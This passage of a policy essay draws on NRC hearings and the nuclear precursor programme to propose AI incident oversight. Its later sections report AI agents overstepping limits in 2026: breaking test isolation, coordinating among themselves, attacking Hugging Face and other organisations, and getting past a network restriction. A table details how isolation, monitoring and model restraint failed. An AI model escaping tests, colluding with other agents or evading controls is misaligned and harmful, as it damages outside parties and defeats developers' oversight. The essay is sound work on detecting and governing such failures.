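The petitioner must also submit at least one admissible contention, a specific point to argue. In an ordinary licensing case, a contention must:

1. state the issue of law or fact;
2. briefly explain its basis;
3. fall within the scope of the proceeding;
4. matter to a finding that the NRC has to make;
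5. set out the supporting facts or expert opinions, with sources;
6. show a genuine dispute by citing the parts of the application that are wrong or the required information that is missing.

A resident who writes only that the reactor is dangerous will fail this test. She has a good chance of passing if she writes that the pump relied on at page 40 would be under water in the flood described on page 90, and supplies a hydrologist's statement.

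A would-be party usually has 60 days from the official notice to file her contentions. After that, she can raise a new one only if it rests on new and materially different information and she files it promptly. Access to the documents is therefore essential, since she can't dispute pages she hasn't seen. If the relevant pages contain protected security information, the NRC can set up a procedure that lets her apply to read them before writing a contention.

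The NRC's Secretary keeps an official file, called a docket, of the filings, exhibits, correspondence, testimony and decisions in each proceeding. This keeps a company's claim, the objection to it and the ruling in one place.

### Why the plant examinations had no docket

Operators did the plant examinations in response to a request for information under their licences, and such requests are not on the list in section 189a. Submitting a study neither granted nor changed a licence, so it did not open a proceeding that outsiders could join. This is an inference from the statute, not a court ruling on the plant examinations.

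An outsider who doubted a study generally had to wait until the operator applied to amend its licence. The NRC had encouraged operators to support these applications with their risk assessments, and an application carries a right to a hearing. Any contention raised there has to matter to the decision, though. A critic could challenge the calculation behind a request to test a pump less often, but not the estimate of fire risk elsewhere in the plant.

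### Indian Point, 1979–1985

The longest public argument over a plant's accident risk began in September 1979, six months after Three Mile Island, when the Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned the NRC to shut the reactors at Indian Point, about 35 miles north of midtown Manhattan. No application from the plant's owners had prompted it. NRC staff refused to close the two working reactors but secured some interim safety measures. In 1981, the Commission ordered a special hearing before a licensing board, though it was not obliged to. The hearing was about whether two licences should continue unchanged, which is the kind of question the hearing right mainly covers.

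The parties disputed how likely a severe accident was, how many people it would harm, whether the emergency plans would work and what closing the reactors would cost. In 1982, the owners submitted a full PRA of both reactors. Sandia National Laboratories reviewed it for the NRC. The intervenors, who included the Union of Concerned Scientists and local groups, could question the experts. The board sent its recommendations to the Commission in October 1983. In May 1985, the Commission decided that both reactors could keep running and that no further safety measures were warranted.

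The owners therefore won the case, but the company that ran one of the reactors had already made improvements before the Commission ruled. The owners' risk study had identified earthquakes, fires and hurricane winds as major contributors to the risk at that reactor. The intervenors deserve only part of the credit, because the owners' analysts found these weaknesses. But without the petition and the hearing, the owners would have had less reason to commission such a thorough study or to make repairs before the ruling.

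### The sea breeze at Pilgrim

The second dispute arose from Entergy's routine application, in January 2006, to run its Pilgrim plant on the Massachusetts coast for another 20 years. Renewal applications must include an analysis of severe accident mitigation alternatives, which lists possible extra safeguards with the costs and benefits of each. The analysis takes accident frequencies from the plant's PRA and adds the harm beyond the site boundary, which the plant examinations had left out.

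The basic calculation is

benefit = reduction in accidents per year × cost of an accident × years of operation.

Suppose that a safeguard would prevent one accident in 100,000 years, an accident would cost $10 billion, and the plant will run for 20 years. Ignoring the discount for future years, the safeguard is worth

0.00001 × $10 billion × 20 = $2 million.

An owner would reject a $3 million safety improvement if its estimated benefit were $2 million. If an accident would cost twice the analyst's estimate, the benefit rises to $4 million and the owner would accept the improvement. At a price of $10 million, the owner would reject it either way.

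Pilgrim Watch, a local citizens' group, argued that Entergy had underestimated the harm. Entergy's model assumed that the wind would carry radioactive material away from the plant in a straight line, which the group considered unrealistic on a coast with sea breezes. The licensing board dismissed the point in 2007 without a full hearing. In 2010, the Commission sent part of it back to the board. After a hearing in 2011, the board ruled for Entergy, finding that more realistic weather assumptions would not have made any further safeguard worth its cost. The NRC renewed the licence in May 2012.

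Pilgrim Watch may have been right about sea breezes, but that didn't help its challenge, because a flaw in the model mattered only if it changed a decision. That test is fair for a cost-benefit analysis but would be a poor one for an AI risk study, from which the company should also learn about its own safeguards. The estimates in an AI risk study are also often too uncertain to show that any correction would change a decision.

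New York State had more success with a similar argument when Entergy applied to renew the Indian Point licences. In 2016 the Commission agreed that Entergy had not justified its assumptions about how long a clean-up would take and how much it would cost, and ordered further analysis. Entergy agreed the next year to close the plant, so the dispute had little time to affect the plant's equipment. Most local groups can't afford lawyers and experts for a case that runs for years, as New York could.

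### Petitions that the NRC must answer

When there is no pending application to contest, anyone can still petition the NRC under section 2.206 of its regulations to modify, suspend or revoke a licence, without proving standing. The official in charge must either start a proceeding or explain in writing why not. The Indian Point case began with such a petition.

These petitions rarely succeed. The NRC's inspector general reported in 2017 that the agency received 38 of them in fiscal years 2013 to 2016 and issued no orders in response. The NRC sometimes deals with a complaint through an inspection instead, but the lack of any order in four years still suggests either that almost every petition was weak or that staff were reluctant to reopen their own decisions.

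A petitioner cannot appeal a refusal to the Commission, though the Commission may review it on its own initiative. Courts seldom review refusals either, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should normally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. The NRC has to give reasons for a refusal, but those reasons usually don't have to satisfy anyone outside the agency.

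### Safety gains and the charge of delay

The best evidence that intervention made reactors safer comes from hearings on a general rule, not on a single plant. The AEC, the NRC's predecessor, held them in 1972 and 1973 to decide how well emergency cooling systems had to work. Intervenors questioned the agency's witnesses at length and brought out doubts among its own experts. The final rule lowered the temperature limit for the fuel's metal cladding in an accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. In 1974, an AEC appeal board wrote that intervenors had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues that licensing boards had examined.

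These examples show that outsiders can find things that companies and regulators miss, but they don't show that a typical hearing does this. Indian Point led to repairs, but Pilgrim did not. Nobody can measure how much more carefully applicants work because they expect a hearing.

The harm from delay is easier to see, and it depends mostly on whether the plant has to wait for the ruling. Seabrook, in New Hampshire, was ready to load fuel in 1986 but did not receive its full-power licence until 1990, largely because of a dispute over evacuation plans, and an idle reactor is expensive. Pilgrim, however, ran throughout its six-year renewal review, so the parties spent time and legal fees but no electricity was lost.

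Some of the delay came from the NRC's own timetable. The agency explained in a rule it proposed in March 2026, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*, that hearings generally did not begin until staff had finished their technical review, and that cases sometimes ran far beyond its non-binding milestones. It expected the changes to save the public, industry and government a combined $51.7 million over five years. That is small compared with the cost of a reactor, though a delay to a finished plant could easily cost more than the changes would save.

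Congress had already asked for faster licensing in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to streamline its hearings and to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on continued operation of existing ones within a year. Several changes followed:

- In November 2025, the NRC revised some of its hearing procedures, as the Federal Register's *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025) records.
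- The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), in force since May, loosened the rules for hearings that the law requires for certain licences. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) describes a companion policy that emphasises early public participation.
- In November 2026, the agency published the final rule on contested hearings, which applies to cases it announces from 3 December.

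The final rule is the most important of these for outsiders. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), it sorts most licensing cases into three tracks by complexity. The NRC expects to complete most hearings within about 11 to 13.5 months, and the simplest in under six. Hearings will begin as soon as practicable after the NRC admits a contention, and will run alongside the staff's review. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that the agency's general counsel, Matt Pociask, promised that the hearing will never be the step that holds up a licensing decision.

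Starting earlier is a clear improvement, since it saves time without excluding anyone. Other changes are harder on intervenors. The staff no longer have to compile a file of relevant documents for the parties. After a set date, anyone who raises a new issue must meet the stricter standard for reopening a closed record, which could matter if a problem emerges late in the staff's review. But the NRC did not change the standing requirements, and it dropped two proposals that would have hurt small groups, one to limit representation by non-lawyers and one to make petitioners argue the merits of their contentions before the agency decided whether to admit them.

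The chairman, Ho Nieh, claims that the rule "preserves public participation while making the hearing process more efficient", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). No case has yet tested this claim. Orrick, another law firm, welcomed the proposed version as a meaningful improvement in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), but warned that the results would depend on how the agency applied it.

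### A file and a right of reply for AI

An AI developer usually needs no licence, so outsiders have no application to contest and no docket. Even if they did, the NRC's new hearing timetable of 11 to 13.5 months would be too slow, because the model in dispute could easily be out of use before the hearing ended.

The regulator can still keep a file on each developer, which should contain every version of the public study, the regulator's letters, outside objections and the company's replies. Readers now have to assemble these from company websites, where a document can change or disappear. A permanent file would cost little and make every other form of challenge easier.

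Public comment on a draft of the perspectives report is the simplest substitute for a hearing. It suits general criticism, such as a claim that all the developers have overlooked a type of attack. The NRC took comments on its draft synthesis but needed about a year to produce the final version. An AI regulator should allow 30 days for comments and publish a reply to each substantial point. Even then, people could comment only once a year, and nobody could use the process to question a particular company.

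A petition is better for a dispute about one study. Suppose Corvane promises to approve bulk messaging by hand but, according to its public study, requires approval only for accounts sending more than 1,000 messages a day. A researcher points out that 500 linked accounts sending 900 messages each could send 450,000 a day without approval. In her petition, she cites the passage and attaches records from 20 test accounts that Corvane failed to stop.

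Her petition would pass most of the NRC's test for a contention. It identifies an error in a particular passage, supports the claim with evidence, and bears on whether a promised safeguard works. The regulator should have to send the petition to Corvane within a week and publish a reasoned decision within 30 days. An official who did not review the study should make the decision. If the researcher is right, the regulator should order Corvane to correct the study and set a date for fixing the safeguard.

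Standing is less useful for AI. People who live near a reactor have an obvious interest in it, but a fraud or cyber attack that uses C4 could affect somebody on another continent. The regulator should let anyone petition and limit the number of petitions by screening them strictly for quality, because language models can write hundreds of plausible objections in an afternoon. The NRC requires whoever signs a filing to certify that its statements are true to the best of their knowledge and that its purpose is not delay. An AI regulator should copy this rule and also make petitioners disclose who is paying them, since a developer's competitors will be tempted to take part.

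Petitions about safeguards that a company's models share will usually be more valuable than petitions about a single model. If C4 is about to retire, a ruling on its refusals may come too late to matter, but its successor will probably rely on the same account checks. As long as the study is not a condition of release, a petition would not delay a release, so most of the nuclear industry's complaint about hearings would not apply.

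Employees may know about problems that outsiders can't see and therefore can't challenge. The researcher can test Corvane's accounts, but she can't know that the night staff have forgotten the new shutdown password. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report certain serious dangers or violations to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The EU's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The main weakness of California's law is its narrow definition of who qualifies for protection, because the person who notices a problem may be a technician or contractor. The law should protect anyone who works on the system. The regulator should also record each substantiated report in the developer's file, without details that would identify the source.

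Court review should come last, and should cover the regulator's decision, not the risk estimate. A judge is poorly placed to decide how often a filter fails but can decide whether the regulator ignored evidence or missed its deadline. Federal appeals courts have exclusive power to review the NRC's final orders under section 189, according to a Justice Department brief. An AI law would need a similar provision that expressly includes refused petitions, because judges would otherwise probably presume that they can't review those refusals. Anyone suing in federal court must also show a concrete injury, which would exclude many people who could petition the regulator. Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, so an outsider who spots a false claim has to persuade that office to act.

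A fuller hearing is justified when the regulator proposes to suspend a model or lift a suspension. This is the closest AI equivalent of suspending a reactor's licence, and it gives the company and outsiders something definite to argue about. The regulator could take written evidence from both sides and rule within 30 days, suspending the model immediately if the danger were urgent. It could also let an outside expert see the confidential material, under the same kind of protection that the NRC uses for security information. Otherwise, only the company and the regulator could argue about the most important evidence.

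## Checking the studies against near misses

Real events can expose mistakes in a risk study that neither the company nor its critics had noticed. Since 1979 the NRC has run a separate programme that estimates how close incidents at reactors came to core damage. An AI regulator can't copy this calculation, but after each incident it can ask which safeguards worked and whether the developer's study had listed what happened.

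### How the NRC scores a near miss

The NRC calls such an event a precursor. It finds candidates in the reports that operators must file when, for example, a safety function fails. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a contractor fully reviews about 100 to 200 of these reports a year, and the first screening removes about 85 per cent of all reports.

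For the events that remain, an analyst changes the NRC's computer model of the plant to match what happened. Anything that failed gets a failure probability of 1. Everything else keeps its usual failure probability, even if it worked during the event, because it could have failed. The model then gives the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have led to core damage.

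Suppose that a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. Emergency power fails twice in 1,000 demands, and when it does, workers fail to restore power in time once in 10. The conditional probability is

1 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000.

This is not a core damage frequency. If the plant loses outside power once every 30 years, the sequence adds only about 1 in 150,000 a year to the plant's total core damage frequency.

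Now suppose one of the plant's two emergency generators was already under repair when the storm came, and the other fails 3 times in 100. The conditional probability rises to 0.03 × 0.1, or 3 in 1,000, because the plant had less protection left against the same storm.

Analysts can also score a weakness when no storm hit while it existed. If inspectors find that one generator was broken for a month, the analyst multiplies the chance of losing outside power in that month, 1 in 360, by the extra risk from having one generator instead of two. The result is about 8 in a million.

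The NRC counts an event as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million. It calls a precursor "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000, and reports significant ones to Congress. The storm would be an important precursor, the storm during repairs a significant one, and the month with a broken generator an ordinary one. The storm during repairs resembles a real event from 1996, when a storm cut outside power to a reactor at the Catawba plant in South Carolina and a faulty breaker left one set of safety equipment without power for nearly two and a half hours. The NRC scored that event at 2 in 1,000.

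Three of the programme's rules would suit AI. Analysts count every fault present at the time, whether or not anyone was to blame. They look for faults that overlapped, even if the operator reported them months apart. And in 1998 the Commission insisted that the work stay independent of the staff who issue licences, who might be reluctant to find that a plant they had approved had come close to an accident.

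The programme excludes security-related reports, much as the plant examinations excluded sabotage. This rule would not suit AI, because it would leave an AI programme with little to study.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

In February 2002, the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found leaks in three of the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. One nozzle came loose during repairs. Coolant containing boric acid had eaten a cavity in the steel around it, leaving only the stainless-steel lining to hold back the coolant over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The operator concluded that that nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

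Two more faults came to light that autumn. After a leak, the emergency pumps must eventually reuse water that collects in a sump at the bottom of the containment. Loose paint and other debris could have blocked the sump's screen, and debris in the water would probably have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) treats the three faults as existing together for one year and changes the plant model accordingly:

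| Input | Usual value | Value for Davis-Besse |
|---|---|---|
| Large coolant leak, per year | 5 in 1 million | 3 in 100 |
| Medium coolant leak, per year | 4 in 100,000 | 1.5 in 100 |
| Small coolant leak, per year | 5 in 10,000 | 17 in 100 |
| Sump fails after a large leak | 5 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 |
| High-pressure pumps fail when reusing sump water after a small or medium leak | Ordinary failure rate | Certain |

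The analysts also assumed that, after a large leak, workers would fail to recover from a blocked sump 80 per cent of the time. Multiplying the three figures for that sequence gives 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048, which is most of the total increase of 6 in 1,000. As of July 2024, no later event had reached the threshold for a significant precursor.

With normal leak frequencies, the sump and pump faults each scored well below 1 in 10,000. They became far more dangerous when combined with a corroded lid, which made a leak much more likely.

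However, the total depends heavily on judgement. Experts had to estimate how large the cavity had been a year before anyone saw it. The figure for the sump is the geometric mean of a range, and other assumptions about the sump gave results from a few in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 10. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* is much more reassuring, describing a blocked sump as unlikely to be a significant threat because the hole would have been fairly small and there was little fibrous material near it. The precursor score is strong evidence that the plant was in serious trouble, but it is not a precise measure of the risk.

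The plant's own examination included this class of accident but apparently missed the cause. *Individual Plant Examination (IPE) for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities*, which Shelton (1993) submitted for the operator, covered small, medium and large leaks and a rupture of the vessel itself. It reported no vulnerabilities and a core damage frequency of 6.6 in 100,000 per year, most of it from accidents that begin with something other than a leak. The NRC acknowledges that reactor designs did not explicitly allow for boric acid corroding the lid until it failed. The one-year increase in risk that the precursor analysts calculated was about 90 times the examination's figure for the whole plant.

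Lochbaum complained in 2000 that plant risk studies assumed reactor vessels could not fail. He was wrong to imply that nobody had considered a ruptured vessel, but right that the vessels deserved scrutiny.

The plant had also had a different kind of warning earlier, in June 1985, when its steam generators lost their water supply. The NRC scored that event at about 1 in 100. The operator made extensive changes in response, and Shelton credits that effort with finding weaknesses before the formal examination began, but none of this helped with the lid. Managers had meanwhile cancelled or postponed a modification that would have given workers better access to the lid, most recently for budget reasons. Every other plant of the same make had made the modification. A regulator that tracked promised improvements across the industry could have asked why this plant had not.

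### Why the scores don't add up to a test

Adding up all the precursor scores and dividing by the number of reactor-years probably doesn't give a reliable check on the core damage frequencies that operators predicted. The NRC's contractors calculated this average in their early reports. Sattison (2004) recounts in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that they found 169 precursors in 1969–79 and estimated 2.3 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. For 1980–81, they found 58 precursors, and their estimate was 14 times lower. Plants had improved after Three Mile Island, but probably not quickly enough to explain the whole drop.

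In such sums, a single event can outweigh all the others combined. The NRC counted 149 precursors in one decade. If each had scored 1 in 100,000, they would have added up to a quarter of the score for Davis-Besse. The total for any period therefore depends mostly on whether it includes one very bad event, and on the guesses behind that event's score.

The early calculations also used the same breakdowns twice. Analysts estimated failure rates from the operating record and then used those rates to score events from the same record, so one failed pump could raise the total both as a precursor and through the scores of other precursors. Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues write in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1984) that reviewers of the first report complained that it mixed actual statistics with conditional probabilities. Plant owners complained that the standard diagrams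 ignored equipment specific to their plants and so exaggerated some events.

The comparison isn't independent either, because analysts score events with a plant model built in much the same way as the operator's risk study. If both leave out corrosion of the lid, they can agree and both be wrong. Analysts also can't score every event. In 1990 they scored 28 precursors and set aside 53 other potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or lacked information.

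Finally, the NRC kept changing its screening rules and models. Sattison, who worked at the laboratory that built some of those models, concludes that nobody should use the annual reports to determine overall trends in risk.

The NRC claims only that the programme gives a "partial check" on the accidents that risk studies predict. A better use, which needs no addition, is to search for parts of accident sequences that existing risk studies missed or predicted poorly, which Cottrell and colleagues list among the programme's aims. Sattison points out that if a noteworthy event has no place in the plant model, the model may be inadequate. AI risk studies can be tested in the same way.

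### The incidents of 2026

Developers' agents broke into outside organisations' computers several times in 2026. In the largest known case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

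METR investigated and published its findings in August 2026. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest cases dated from April, Anadolu Agency reported that month. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India.

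These incidents all began in the developers' own tests and training, not with a criminal customer. A study limited to released products would not have covered that work.

### Why nobody can compute the conditional probability

The nuclear calculation estimates how likely an event was to reach an agreed end state. The end state proposed earlier for cyber offence was a model gaining access to a computer system without the system owner's permission. By that definition, the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure reached the end state, so they were not near misses.

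A regulator could ask instead how likely the Hugging Face attack was to grow into a catastrophe. But there is no agreed diagram of the steps in between, and nobody has the records to tell how likely each step is. Suppose three more things had to go wrong: the agents had to choose a more dangerous target, get into it, and do serious damage before anyone stopped them. If an analyst gives each step a probability of 1 per cent, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 in a million. If another analyst gives each step 50 per cent, it is 1 in 8. The first result only just qualifies as a precursor on the NRC's scale, and the second is 125 times the threshold for a significant one.

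The number of agents adds little evidence, because 700 copies of similar software exchanging messages are closer to one trial than to 700. A different model given a different task might not stop at trying to understand a scoring system.

### Checking safeguard by safeguard

The regulator can drop the probability and keep the rest of the method. After each incident, it would list every safeguard that stood between the model and serious harm, and record whether it failed, held or never came into play. The public facts about the Hugging Face attack support a rough version:

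| Safeguard | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of agents from one another | Failed | More than 70,000 messages and files passed between them |
| Barrier between the test and outside systems | Failed | The agents reached Hugging Face |
| The models' own restraint | Failed in about 700 agents | The other 500 may have refused or may never have had the chance |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Too slow | OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended |
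| The target's defences | Failed to keep the agents out | Hugging Face did disclose the attack within three days of its end |
| Stopping the agents | Unclear | OpenAI moved to contain them on 20 July, after the attack was over |
| Checks on customers' accounts | Not tested | The agents were not working for a customer |

The last two rows are easy to misread. A safeguard that never came into play deserves no credit for the outcome, and neither does a shutdown that came after the attackers had finished.

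The table also shows faults that made one another more serious. Poor isolation between agents would have mattered less if the barrier around the whole test had been secure, as would the leaky barrier if monitoring had raised an alarm within an hour. A company that investigates each fault separately might rate all three as minor.

Next, the regulator would compare the event with the developer's last study. The study may have listed the sequence and described the safeguards correctly. It may have listed the sequence but relied on a safeguard that failed, which would then need to be repaired and retested. Or it may have listed only the general danger, as the Davis-Besse examination did, or missed the event altogether. Either of these last two cases would call for a wider search, because a method that missed one sequence has probably missed others.

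### OpenAI's statements before and after

OpenAI's public statements show how far an outsider can take this comparison. In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company treated a newly launched model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework required adequate safeguards before a High model was released. Only a model at the next level, "Critical", also needed them during development. The framework listed models undermining their own safeguards as a subject for research and set no threshold for it.

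The warning about capability was sound, since OpenAI's agents proved able to break into a real company. But a capability level doesn't describe an accident sequence, such as that the attack might start inside one of OpenAI's own tests or that the agents might organise it among themselves. OpenAI had not yet classed any model as Critical in July, so the 2025 framework did not require the extra safeguards at the time of the attack. On these statements alone, the fairest conclusion is that OpenAI had listed the general danger.

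The wording changed soon afterwards. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named it OpenAI's first Critical model. This was not an admission about July, because Astra was a new model and the levels measure what a model can do. OpenAI might have raised the level even if the attack had never happened.

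Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack. That is probably a good idea, but it makes later comparisons harder, because a capability level may keep its name while its definition changes. Outsiders can usually only guess whether a change in level comes from a new model, new evidence or a new definition. A regulator should therefore make each developer print the old entry beside the new one after an incident and state which of the three caused the change.

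### What developers must report

Such a programme depends on hearing about incidents. Reactor operators have to report any failure of a safety function, and the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant who would notice a missing report. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". The first precursor study started from about 19,400 such reports, and fewer than one in a hundred described a precursor. The AI laws cover a much narrower range of incidents.

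| Scheme | What developers must report | Deadline | Does it cover near misses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Injury or death from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only the deception clause |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including deaths, disrupted infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | Mainly as background to a serious incident |
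| Ortega's proposal | Any event that weakens a claim in the developer's safety argument | 24 hours | Yes |

If nobody is hurt in an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the duty to report it under the California law would depend on the deception clause. That clause excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, and applies only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company's lawyers could dispute both conditions for longer than the 15 days allowed for reporting. The EU Code is clearer, because it gives developers that sign it five days to report their model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither would reliably cover an agent that gets out of a test and then does nothing harmful, which is the sort of event a precursor programme is meant to collect.

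Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, has the best definition of an incident for this purpose. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model can't help someone without security training find and exploit weaknesses in realistic conditions. Anything that weakened such a claim would count as an incident, whether or not it hurt anyone. A government agency would then investigate the cause, with access to the model, and could order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. Ortega borrows these powers from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

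The proposal has two gaps. First, it covers only models that a company has released to the public, so it could miss the break-ins during tests unless companies also wrote cases for internal use, which Ortega notes they could in principle do. Second, because the company writes the claims, it also decides what can weaken them. The claim "Our test agents cannot reach outside systems" would have led to a report in July, but "We take reasonable care to isolate our tests" might not have.

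The regulator could close the second gap by writing a few claims itself and requiring every developer to report anything that contradicts them. Three claims would cover most known incidents: that no model acts on an outside system without permission, that no model gets around a control the company relies on, and that the company can stop any model within the time stated in its study. This would produce many trivial reports, as the nuclear rules did, and the regulator would need staff to screen out most of them.

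### When companies choose what to disclose

Until such a duty exists, the public record depends partly on what companies choose to disclose. This distorts comparisons, because a company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds looks worse than one that never searches. Even an honest developer can report only what it has noticed. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

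Suppose two developers, Corvane and Ostrey, carry out the same number of test runs. Corvane monitors all of its runs and reports 12 cases of agents leaving the test environment. Ostrey monitors one in ten and reports 2. If Ostrey's monitored runs are typical, it had about 20 cases in total, more than Corvane, even though it reported one-sixth as many. Every incident report should therefore state how many runs the company carried out and what share it monitored. Those two figures would help more in comparing companies fairly than a longer description of each incident.

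Contractors create another gap. If Corvane and Ostrey both hire the same firm to run their hacking tests and the firm leaves a connection open, each developer may think the result is the other's problem, or the firm's. The duty should fall on both the contractor and the developer whose model got out. The regulator should count this as one shared fault, record which developers it exposed, and ask the contractor's other customers to check their own tests the same week.

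Fear of consequences will suppress reports too. Sattison names it, along with trade secrets, as a barrier that any precursor programme has to deal with. As with alarming risk estimates, the regulator should fine a company for hiding an incident, not for reporting it. Random checks of test logs would help enforce that policy, since a company that expects no checks has little to gain from reporting honestly.

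Sattison also warns that the NRC's programme stayed narrow for years because the NRC set it up in the alarm after Three Mile Island and was urgently looking for another accident like it. Analysts ranked events by how close each had come to disaster and neglected how often each type of fault occurred. An AI programme founded after the summer of 2026 could easily spend its first years looking for another swarm of agents. From the start, it should rank events by how close they came to disaster and also count how often each type of fault occurs, because a monitor that fails harmlessly every week may be a better warning than one spectacular break-in.
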